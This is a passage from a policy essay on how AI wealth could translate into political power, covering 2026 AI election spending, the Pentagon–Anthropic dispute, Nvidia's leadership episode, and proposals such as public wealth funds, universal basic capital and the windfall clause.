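Swedish owners resisted much harder when unions wanted their companies as well as their taxes. In 1976 the unions backed a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner requiring large firms to give new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to worker-controlled funds. Business groups campaigned against it for years. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and the next centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s. Sweden shows that democracy can survive very concentrated ownership. But Swedish workers could also strike,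 unlike the couple in Ohio, so Sweden doesn't show that democracy can survive such ownership once most people have no work.

### What the AI industry's election money bought

The most direct way to turn wealth into political power is to spend it on elections. AI companies and investors did this in the November 2026 US elections, mostly through super PACs, which are campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums. Donors to Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter rules. Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million raised by one part of the Public First network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

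Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

Leading the Future's record makes it look more influential than it was, because the group mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. In March, for example, it backed three winners of Republican primaries in safe Republican seats (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). Such support may earn a donor gratitude, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested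 general-election races by late October.

Closer races better show what the money could do. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, groups opposed to regulation spent more than $4 million on Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

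Defeating Bores also mobilised supporters of AI regulation and angered OpenAI's own employees, and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political groups, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which cites the New York Times. By election day, two thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

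These results are evidence against the idea that AI money already controls American elections. They are weaker evidence about what it could do later, because the donors spent so little of what they had. Anthropic's $40 million was about five hours of its revenue in the third quarter. Musk spent more than $445 million across all the elections, about 0.06% of the $700 billion fortune that Amodei attributed to him in January, which is like a family with $200,000 spending about $127. AI companies also spent much of their money fighting each other, which they would have less reason to do if Congress were voting on a tax that all of them would pay.

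Money is also more useful for stopping laws than for electing people. Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that this applies to any AI regulation. It would also apply to a law that raised a flat transfer, so AI developers would need only 41 senators to keep the payment frozen.

A donor can't count on those senators, though. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's election for governor, and he then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

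### Who gets their way in Congress?

Legislators can listen to rich people whoever wins elections. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They compared each proposal's outcome with the views of people on middle incomes, people near the top tenth of incomes, and organised interest groups.

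Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Once they accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that Gilens and Page's statistical method tends to underestimate the middle's influence when the two groups' opinions are so similar.

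Gilens and Page answered that getting what you want isn't the same as having influence. People may get the policies they want only because they agree with those who have influence, so it takes a disagreement to show who has it. That is a fair point, but a split of 53 to 47 doesn't look much like rule by the rich.

For AI, the 90% may matter more than the 53%. An accountant and her wealthy client both want good roads, low inflation and a growing economy, so she often benefits when Congress listens to him. Their interests would conflict much more directly over the size of a flat transfer, because he would pay for it and she would live on it. If most politics were about that payment, ordinary people could no longer count on the rich to want the same things they do.

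The affluent people in the study were also much less wealthy than AI founders. A household near the 90th percentile of income earned about $146,000 in 2012, so many of these people were managers and dentists. We can't infer from the study how much influence someone with $100 billion has.

### When the government needs the firms

A company could also gain power because the government can't do without its services. The American military was already using Claude in classified systems when it fell out with Anthropic, the model's developer, early in 2026. Claude was reportedly used in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera. The Pentagon still began removing Claude, which it could do because several other companies sell models that can do similar work.

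Nvidia is much harder to replace. In July 2025 Trump said he had thought about breaking the company up to create competition, until he "found out it's not easy in that business". Mukherjee (2025), in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*, put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at more than 90%. That same month, the government dropped a ban on selling one of Nvidia's chips to China after Huang had lobbied against it for weeks. The official reason was a trade deal over rare earth minerals, so his lobbying may have mattered less than it seemed. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Trump's decision on Nvidia suggest that a supplier's power depends mainly on whether the government can replace it, and only partly on how useful it is.

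There is less sign that the US government depends on AI firms for taxes. OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money, so they can't owe much tax on profits. Even if Nvidia kept earning profits at its latest rate and paid the full 21% federal tax on them, it would owe around $70 billion a year, a little over 1% of federal revenue. In Ireland, three companies supply roughly an eighth of government revenue. Ireland's long fight to avoid collecting Apple's back taxes is the best evidence that depending on a few companies for tax can change what a government does, but it is only one case, and Irish ministers gave other reasons for the fight.

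The American government currently depends on AI firms more for growth and share prices than for funding income support. Trump "has staked the nation's economic growth on artificial intelligence", according to PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026). Voters can depend on AI firms in this way too. Someone whose pension holds Nvidia shares might oppose a tax that would be good for the country but bad for her retirement.

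Finally, the richest owner's wealth might grow faster than everyone else's until nobody could stand up to him. Part of this claim has good support. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng et al., 2020) uses Norwegian tax records to show that richer people tend to earn higher returns, and that extra risk doesn't fully explain the difference. Over decades, even a small difference in returns can produce a large difference in wealth.

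But the Norwegian data are about wealth, and Norway is still a democracy that taxes the rich heavily. No comparable evidence shows one owner outgrowing a state. To do that, the owner would have to spend decades keeping the government from taxing, breaking up or seizing their holdings.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can still do great damage to an AI company that defies them. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, cancelled its military contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

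Anthropic sued over both designations and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the first was illegal and amounted to "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She had to decide whether the government was punishing the company for publicly criticising its views on AI.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have had "noble intentions" but said the law was concerned with what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the military version of Claude once it was in use. But the judges thought it was enough that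 the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

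So the state could punish Anthropic but couldn't make it obey. Anthropic says the ban cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it kept its restrictions, and in November it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, a record for a listing. Within the federal government, the ban covers only defence work. A president determined to ruin the company could go much further, but he would have to get past the courts, and he would hurt many businesses that use Claude.

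The dispute may reassure people who fear that AI firms will become more powerful than elected governments, since the Pentagon can exclude a supplier that wants a say in how the army fights. But a leader planning the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe would also want to remove a supplier's limits on how the military uses AI. Hegseth may only have wanted the military to decide which lawful uses to allow, but a later official with worse intentions could still punish a developer for refusing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could turn a law aimed at hostile suppliers into one the government can use against American companies whose restrictions it dislikes.

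### The White House and Nvidia

In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after revelations of affairs, including one with a woman suspected of spying for China. The board turned down his offer to come back. Trump wanted him back, and Vice President JD Vance made the case to the directors, according to The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned, and Trump said it had "decided to do what we wanted them to do."

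Trump had also joined a board meeting by telephone, according to a Semafor report cited in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). Nvidia said that input from senior officials had made its board confident that Huang posed no risk to national security. Federal investigators were still looking into the alleged Chinese operation at the time.

This is one of the clearest examples of a president getting his way with a company's board, but it was a weak test of who was in charge. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day Huang returned, so the directors had their own good reason to agree. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump has since considered having the government buy a stake in Nvidia. Making the company do something that cost its shareholders a lot of money would be stronger evidence of the government's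 power over it.

Trump may also have felt that he had to act. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS News, that he "saw little choice" but to fight for Huang's return. If so, Nvidia had power over the president without having to threaten him, because he needed it to succeed.

Huang's influence came from the belief among investors, customers and the president that the AI boom needed him, not from shareholder votes. He owns about 3.6% of Nvidia and has no special voting shares, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). With about 24 billion Nvidia shares in existence, the jump in Nvidia's share price made his stake worth roughly $35 billion more in a day. A person can therefore owe part of a fortune to a politician's help, which makes it hard to say which depends on the other.

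Trump and Huang both got what they wanted, so asking whether governments control AI firms or the reverse may be the wrong way to look at cases like this. The couple in Ohio would have more to fear from an alliance between a president and an AI developer than from a fight between them, since each could protect the other from people who might restrain them. Many people could still restrain them in 2026. Lawmakers from both parties objected to Huang's return, three House committees were due to interview him, and voters had just given Democrats control of Congress.

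### Which danger matters more?

Some people who worry about power seizures think inequality matters little by comparison. They argue that if nobody takes over the state, voters can raise taxes on AI owners later and, even after a bad decade, replace a Congress that kept income support too low. In their view, a dictator who took power with an obedient machine army might never be removed, even if incomes were equal.

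Others think people are more likely to lose power through dependence than through a coup. Coups in rich democracies are extremely rare and enormously risky to attempt, whereas people can lose influence gradually without anyone plotting it. If Drago and Laine's intelligence curse took hold, people might have no power left to seize by the time the government mistreated them.

How much these two sides disagree depends on how often dependence leads to a lasting loss of political control. Nobody has good numbers for these risks, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a lasting AI-enabled coup and a 30% chance that most people come to depend on a few firms. If one in ten dependent societies permanently lost control of its rulers, dependence would add another 3% risk, as much as coups do. If one in a hundred did, dependence would add only 0.3%. Two people could agree on both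 of the starting chances and still set different priorities because they disagreed about how often dependence leads to that loss of control.

People who put coups first would need to show that voters without jobs can still win a fight over taxes against very rich owners. The defeat of so much tech money in 2026 helps their case, but most of those voters had jobs, and they weren't voting on whether to take half of Nvidia's profits. Those who put coups first would also need to show that economic concentration doesn't make coups easier, which looks difficult. If one company supplied AI to the army, the police and the tax office, a plotter would have to corrupt only one group of engineers, whereas with ten suppliers the plotter would still have to deal with the other nine.

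People who think economic dependence comes before the loss of political power would need evidence from an established democracy. Oil-rich dictatorships mostly show that money helps rulers who already face no real elections. A much stronger case would be a democracy where people came to rely more on transfers and then had less success in getting the policies they voted for, without anyone first tampering with elections or the courts. So far, American pensioners are evidence against this view.

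The disagreement affects which laws people would support. A bill might, for example, let the president take over the data centres of any AI developer that refused to pay the tax that funds the Ohio couple's transfer. Someone who mainly feared dependence might support it, because the developers would have to pay. Someone who mainly feared a coup would want a court to decide first, because otherwise the president could commandeer the country's most capable AI by accusing its owner of tax evasion.

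## Which ways of sharing AI income leave people less dependent?

The couple in Ohio could get their $27,000 from a tax, from shares they own, or from a company that chooses to be generous. The money would buy the same groceries in each case, but some sources would be much easier for somebody else to cut off. Five questions help to compare them:

1. Does the payment grow with the economy's output?
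2. Who votes the shares that produce it?
3. Who can stop it?
4. Does it depend on AI firms alone?
5. Does it join the power of the state to the power of the companies?

### Control over capital

Trammell and Ho rank five arrangements, from least to most, by how much control each gives citizens over the machines and companies that earn the money. The ranking leaves out how much a government collects.

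Philanthropy gives recipients no control. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who refuse to deal with any owner who doesn't give money away, so that transfers continue without a law requiring them. The owners could renegotiate at any time, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

Under UBI, citizens have a little control over firms because they elect the lawmakers who tax and regulate them. With a public wealth fund, which Trammell and Ho call a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also act as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives citizens more control by letting them vote their own shares and collect their own dividends.

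Adding "kill switches" to universal basic capital would give people the most control. Each citizen would own particular machines and could redirect, shut down or even destroy them. If the Ohio man owned a few warehouse robots, he could switch them off in protest, much as he could once have refused to drive. Trammell and Ho offer this as an extreme illustration and warn of immense risks if it were done badly. For example, a hacker might gain access to the switches, or a government with a machine army might confiscate them.

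The ranking has exceptions. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund with a large block of votes might direct companies better than millions of scattered shareholders. They also mention universal basic services, in which the state provides free necessities such as food and housing. These services change what people receive but not who controls the capital.

People could buy shares with a cash UBI, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons to hand out shares instead. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, because a few people who owned most of the world's autonomous drones could threaten the rest. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than a household, and in private companies that small investors can't reach.

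They don't think transfers must collapse without such control. Rich people pay their taxes partly because other people's taxes fund the courts that would punish them for cheating. But this arrangement works among people who have something to contribute, and the couple in Ohio would have nothing to contribute.

The table applies the five questions to typical versions of each scheme.

| | Grows with output? | Who votes the shares? | Who can stop it? | AI firms alone? | Joins state and company power? |
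|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-funded UBI | Only if the law links it to output | Existing owners | The legislature | No, if the tax is broad | A little |
| Public fund that votes its AI shares | If AI profits do | Government appointees | The legislature, or firms that pay no dividends | Yes | Yes |
| Public fund with non-voting shares in many industries | Roughly, through profits | Existing owners | The legislature | No | Somewhat |
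| Universal basic capital | Roughly, through profits | Citizens or their fund managers | Firms can cut dividends, and a law could seize the shares | Depends on the shares | Very little |
| Company payments | If the company wishes | Usually the company's existing owners | The company | Yes | Very little |
| Computing allowance | Only if it is a share of capacity | Existing owners | Whoever runs the computers | Yes | Depends on who runs them |

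### Two older plans

Sam Altman's 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, proposed combining a tax with universal basic capital. Each year an "American Equity Fund" would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, in cash. Every adult would receive an equal part of the shares and cash.

Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and land at about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that a 2.5% tax would reduce their value by 15%, which leaves $136 trillion. The tax on that amount, divided among 250 million adults, comes to about $13,600 each, close to his figure of $13,500.

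If recipients kept all their shares, the original owners' stake in each company would shrink to 78% after ten years and to 50% after about 27. But people without wages would have to sell shares to pay rent, and richer people would probably buy them.

The payment Altman proposed would grow with the value of companies and land, and it wouldn't depend on AI firms alone. He also suggested a constitutional amendment setting minimum and maximum tax rates. His aim was to stop voters from voting themselves ever larger payments, but a minimum rate would also stop Congress from cutting the tax to almost nothing.

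*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI developers voluntarily sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits they later make. In an illustrative schedule, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

If world output is $120 trillion, Nvidia would owe only about $1.4 billion on profits that are running at about $261 billion a year. A firm with $2.4 trillion in annual profit would owe about $250 billion, or roughly $30 for every person in the world.

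Firms might agree early to share very large profits because they think such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs them little. The promise would be worth most to the public if a few developers came to dominate the economy, but those developers would then also have the most reason to escape it. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped investors' returns, and it later dropped the cap. A signed contract would be stronger if someone outside the company could sue to enforce it.

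### A public stake in AI companies

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposed a nationally managed fund that AI companies would help start. The fund would invest in other businesses as well as AI firms, according to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*. Payments would then depend less on the AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the Intelligence Age is a policymercial* dismisses the paper as marketing, partly because some of the paper's ideas give government no role. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing potential grant recipients, but the fund was still only a proposal.

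On 18 June, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill proposing a much larger version. According to his summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related revenue would give half their shares to a federal fund. The bill covers data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations within 90 days.

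Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list Congress provided, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals could conflict, for example if a safer product earned less.

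Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to distribute 5% of its value each year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each US resident. A payment of that size would leave nothing for the housing, education and health care that the bill also mentions.

It is also unclear where the $350 billion would come from. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so it would need dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies normally pay the same dividend on every ordinary share, so to pay the fund $350 billion they would have to pay another $350 billion to the owners of the other half. The total of $700 billion is more than two and a half times Nvidia's annual profit at its latest rate.

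If the AI boom collapsed, a family that had come to rely on the dividend from Bernie Sanders's public ownership plan would lose income. Sanders said in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) that the public wouldn't lose money in a collapse, but he is right only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

The bill has one sponsor, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, so a new version could get further, but Trump could veto it.

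Trump has encouraged the general idea. In June he said the public could become partners in AI companies and would then "like it better", according to Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan*. He later said he would meet 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss giving something back, according to IBTimes UK's *The Billionaire Tax Backfire?*.

Trump's officials disagreed about how to share AI wealth. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into children's investment accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to a Semafor report cited in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance said Trump favoured "pre-distribution", meaning shares in the companies instead of cash.

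Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) cites July reports that Altman had held preliminary talks about offering the government 5% of OpenAI and wanted other leading AI companies to put similar stakes into a government-run fund. In October Trump said he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalising the leading developers, according to Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*. In February 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but none exists, and an executive order can't create one, as the Cato Institute analyst Tad DeHaven points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

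### What the stakes are worth

Stakes that sound enormous amount to little per person when divided among everyone. The last column of this table assumes that a fund pays out 3% of its value a year, as Norway's normally does, so that it can last indefinitely.

| | Value | For each US resident, once | For each US resident, every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SpaceX share for every child | $11 billion | $32 | $1 |
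| The government's Intel stake in April 2026 | $36 billion | $105 | $3 |
| 5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $219 | $7 |
| The fund in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,400 | $612 |
| A fund that could pay every adult $12,000 a year | $107 trillion | $312,000 | $9,360 |

A 5% stake in one developer would give a family of four a one-time payment of $875, or about $26 a year. If ten companies of that size each gave 5%, the family would get about $260 a year.

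AI shares could become much more valuable. If the fund in Sanders's bill grew tenfold, it could pay each resident about $6,100 a year, roughly two thirds of the cost of Nayebi's benchmark transfer. Higher returns would also let a fund pay out more than 3%. But other people's incomes would probably have grown by then too, so the couple could still be far behind.

### Government stakes in Intel and Nvidia

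The US government acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, using federal support it had promised the company but not yet paid. Intel's filing describes the stake as passive, with no board seat or governance rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The shares do carry votes, but the government agreed to cast them as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions. The stake had risen to $36 billion by April 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. The public has a large paper gain, but households receive no dividend from it.

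The government instead holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some company decisions. A government can therefore have either a share of a company's value or control over the company, with almost none of the other.

Reuters, citing Semafor's report of 1 December, said Trump had privately raised the idea of a federal stake in Nvidia, but not with the company. Nobody has said how large the stake would be or how the government would pay for it. If the government bought shares at the market price, taxpayers would own $10 billion of shares for every $10 billion they spent, and would gain only if the shares later did well. A stake makes the public richer at the outset only if the owners give it away, sell it below the market price or hand it over as a tax.

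### Shares in people's own names

In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, Cannon (2026) proposes giving adults their own investments in technology stocks. Each account would start with $1,000 to $5,000 in a technology index fund, according to The News International's *New plan would let Americans share in AI gains through stock accounts* (2026). Funding accounts for about 267 million adults would cost $267 billion to $1.3 trillion.

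At a 3% payout, such an account would give its owner $30 to $150 a year at first. To replace the $13,500 payment, each adult in Ohio would need $450,000 of shares, or $135,000 if returns rose enough to support a 10% payout. Account holders could reinvest their dividends while they still earned wages, but someone who had already lost a job couldn't wait decades for the balance to grow.

Elon Musk has pledged to give every American child one SpaceX share in 2027. He said this would be "the first of many" but didn't explain how it would work. A share was worth about $150, so the gift would cost nearly $11 billion, or about 1.2% of his fortune, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026). At SpaceX's valuation of nearly $2 trillion, the children would together own about 0.5% of the company and have almost no influence over it, even if they all voted the same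 way.

Giving shares to people who need cash may not keep ownership widely spread. From 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply while inflation was very high, or entrusted them to investment funds that failed. Company managers and other insiders ended up owning much of these companies. A poor couple in Ohio might also sell their AI shares to repair a car or pay a hospital bill.

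A law could forbid people to sell their shares or borrow against them. They would then keep their income but couldn't use their capital in an emergency. A compromise might let them sell small amounts each year, with cash support for emergencies.

### Payments that a company controls

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October. It said it would commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic.

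Anthropic says the fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund and other pledges would together dedicate about 20% of the company to public purposes. But the fund might give its money to charities, so the couple in Ohio can't count on receiving any of it.

The board could add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a starting point that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that these additions are discretionary and that Anthropic hasn't explained how it will calculate the increases. If the company grew to ten times its starting value, the fund could reach 15% if each 50% rise were measured from the previous one, which gives five complete steps, or 41% if every rise were measured from the starting value, which gives 18.

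Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so probably nobody would vote the fund's shares. Anthropic's ownership of the fund would matter more to recipients. If its board decided to spend less or to help different people, a family with no contract would have no obvious way to object. Anthropic could reduce this dependence by moving the shares to a separate trust required to pay a fixed percentage to named groups of people.

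### Computing instead of cash

Altman suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that everyone might receive a share of a future AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. OpenAI's April paper is less specific. According to The Decoder, it argues that people need access to AI to take part in the economy, much as they need literacy or electricity.

A computing allowance would help people who could do something useful with it. The Ohio woman might use hers to run a small business. But if AI could run the business without her, her customers could go directly to an AI system. She would then have to sell her computing to pay for food, and her income would depend on the price of computing.

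A fixed amount of computing would be a poor substitute for wages. If the price of computing halved every year, an allowance worth $1,000 at the start would be worth about $31 after five years. An equal share of the country's total computing capacity would hold its value much better, because each person's amount would rise as companies built more computers. This share would resemble universal basic capital, except that everyone's income would depend on a single industry.

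If an AI developer ran the computers, it could change the terms or close a user's account. But citizens would have some of the bargaining power that workers once had if they could move their allowance to another provider or collectively withhold it.

### When the regulator is a shareholder

A large public stake would spread income more widely but would also give the government a reason to protect the companies' profits. DeHaven objects that the government already buys from these firms, taxes them and investigates them, so it couldn't regulate them neutrally if it also owned part of them.

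Suppose a safety law would reduce AI firms' dividends by 20%. If each citizen received $1,020 a year from the fund in Sanders's bill, the law would cost each of them about $200 a year. If the fund held only a 5% stake in the same companies, each citizen would receive $102 and lose about $20. Voters would find it much easier to support the law in the second case, but they would also get very little money from the fund.

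The American government already faces a milder version of this conflict. Under a January 2026 rule, when it licenses certain sales of AI chips to China, it takes part of the proceeds, an estimated 15% to 20% according to Mint. The Treasury therefore loses money when officials refuse a licence on security grounds. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) warns that a stake in Nvidia could further complicate decisions about export controls.

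A public stake in a company can also make it harder for the government to let that company fail. In Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*, the economist Gary Hufbauer says governments that have put money into a company tend to give it more. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still fund them with other money.

The greater danger is that a stake with votes would give one office control over the whole industry. Under Sanders's bill, the commissioners would control roughly half the ordinary votes at every large AI company. They might stop an unsafe product, or make developers offer cheap services to schools. But a president with four loyal commissioners could also press every developer to remove its limits on military use. The companies could then no longer check one another, which would make it easier to stage a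 coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe.

Trump has already acquired government stakes in companies without asking Congress. According to CBS News, he called for Intel's chief executive to resign and days later announced the government's stake in the company. DeHaven describes the portfolio, which Cato puts at 41 companies, as improvised and created without legislation. A public wealth fund established by law would be safer than these deals because Congress could set its limits in advance.

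To reduce the conflict, the fund could hold non-voting shares or agree to vote with each company's board, as the government mostly must at Intel. Then no commissioner could direct the companies, but the government would still profit when the companies profited.

Independent trustees could vote the shares instead. If nine trustees served nine-year terms, with one seat opening each year, a president would choose only four in a single term. If courts, states and citizens' groups chose some of the trustees, no president could appoint a majority. This would work only if the president couldn't dismiss trustees and the trustees had no financial interest in the companies.

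The fund could also own shares in many industries. If AI firms supplied a fifth of its dividends, a 20% fall in those dividends would reduce the payment by only 4%. Norway's fund limits its holding in any public company to 10%, according to TAG24, and critics contrast this with the 50% in Sanders's bill. But if the fund tracked a stock index, it would hold companies in proportion to their value. If AI firms then grew from a fifth of the stock market to four fifths, most of the fund would be invested in AI just when people needed protection from the industry's problems.

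Putting the shares in individually owned accounts would end the government's control of them. Citizens would still want the firms to make high profits, but no single office could vote all their shares. In practice, a few fund managers might cast most of the votes, so the law would need to let account holders choose how to vote or give their votes to someone they trusted. A hostile government could still seize the accounts, but it would have to take property from millions of people openly.

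People would probably be least dependent if they owned shares in a broad range of companies and also received a tax-funded payment linked to output. The tax would still provide an income if dividends fell, and dividends could still rise if Congress froze the payment. If a household had an independent 10% chance of losing each source over a decade, its chance of losing both would be 1%. The risks are not independent, since a severe crash could reduce dividends and tax revenue together. Two sources would still be safer than one, though they would not protect a household from a dictator who could take both.

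### Sharing less by concentrating less

Competition policy would reduce the need for transfers by limiting how much money AI firms collect. Regulators could block mergers between leading developers, stop cloud companies from favouring their own models, and require AI companies to let customers move their data easily. If competition made AI cheaper, people would benefit without receiving a payment, but they would still need some income to buy things.

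Public ownership of competing AI companies could weaken competition between them. Suppose one developer cuts its prices and gains $6 billion in profit, but its rival loses $10 billion. A private owner of only the first company would gain from the price cut, but a fund that owned half of both companies would lose $2 billion, so its managers might prefer that neither cut prices. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, 2018) estimated that overlapping ownership had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, though other economists dispute this. The risk is another argument for giving the fund non-voting shares or limiting how much of each company it can own.

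Governments could also try to keep human work valuable, for example by changing tax rules that favour machines over workers. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that correcting the tax system's bias towards capital would raise employment by about 4% and labour's share of income by about 0.8 percentage points. That would be worthwhile today, but it would not preserve most jobs if machines could do all of them better and far more cheaply.

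A law could go further and reserve certain work for people. Suppose clients had to pay the Ohio woman $60,000 for accounts that AI could prepare for $15,000. The extra $45,000 would be a transfer from her clients, who would have a reason to lobby against the law. But the money would come from many clients instead of one government office. If the accounts were invalid without her approval, she would also keep some power, because she could refuse to approve them.

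The power to refuse matters most in jobs that control the state. Requiring that judges, tax inspectors and some of the officers who command military machines be human would cost much less than protecting every accountant's job. A president who wanted to close parliament or stop opponents' payments would then still need people who could refuse. Governments might abandon this rule if they thought it made their armies slower than a rival's, so it would be easier to keep in courts and tax offices than in the military.
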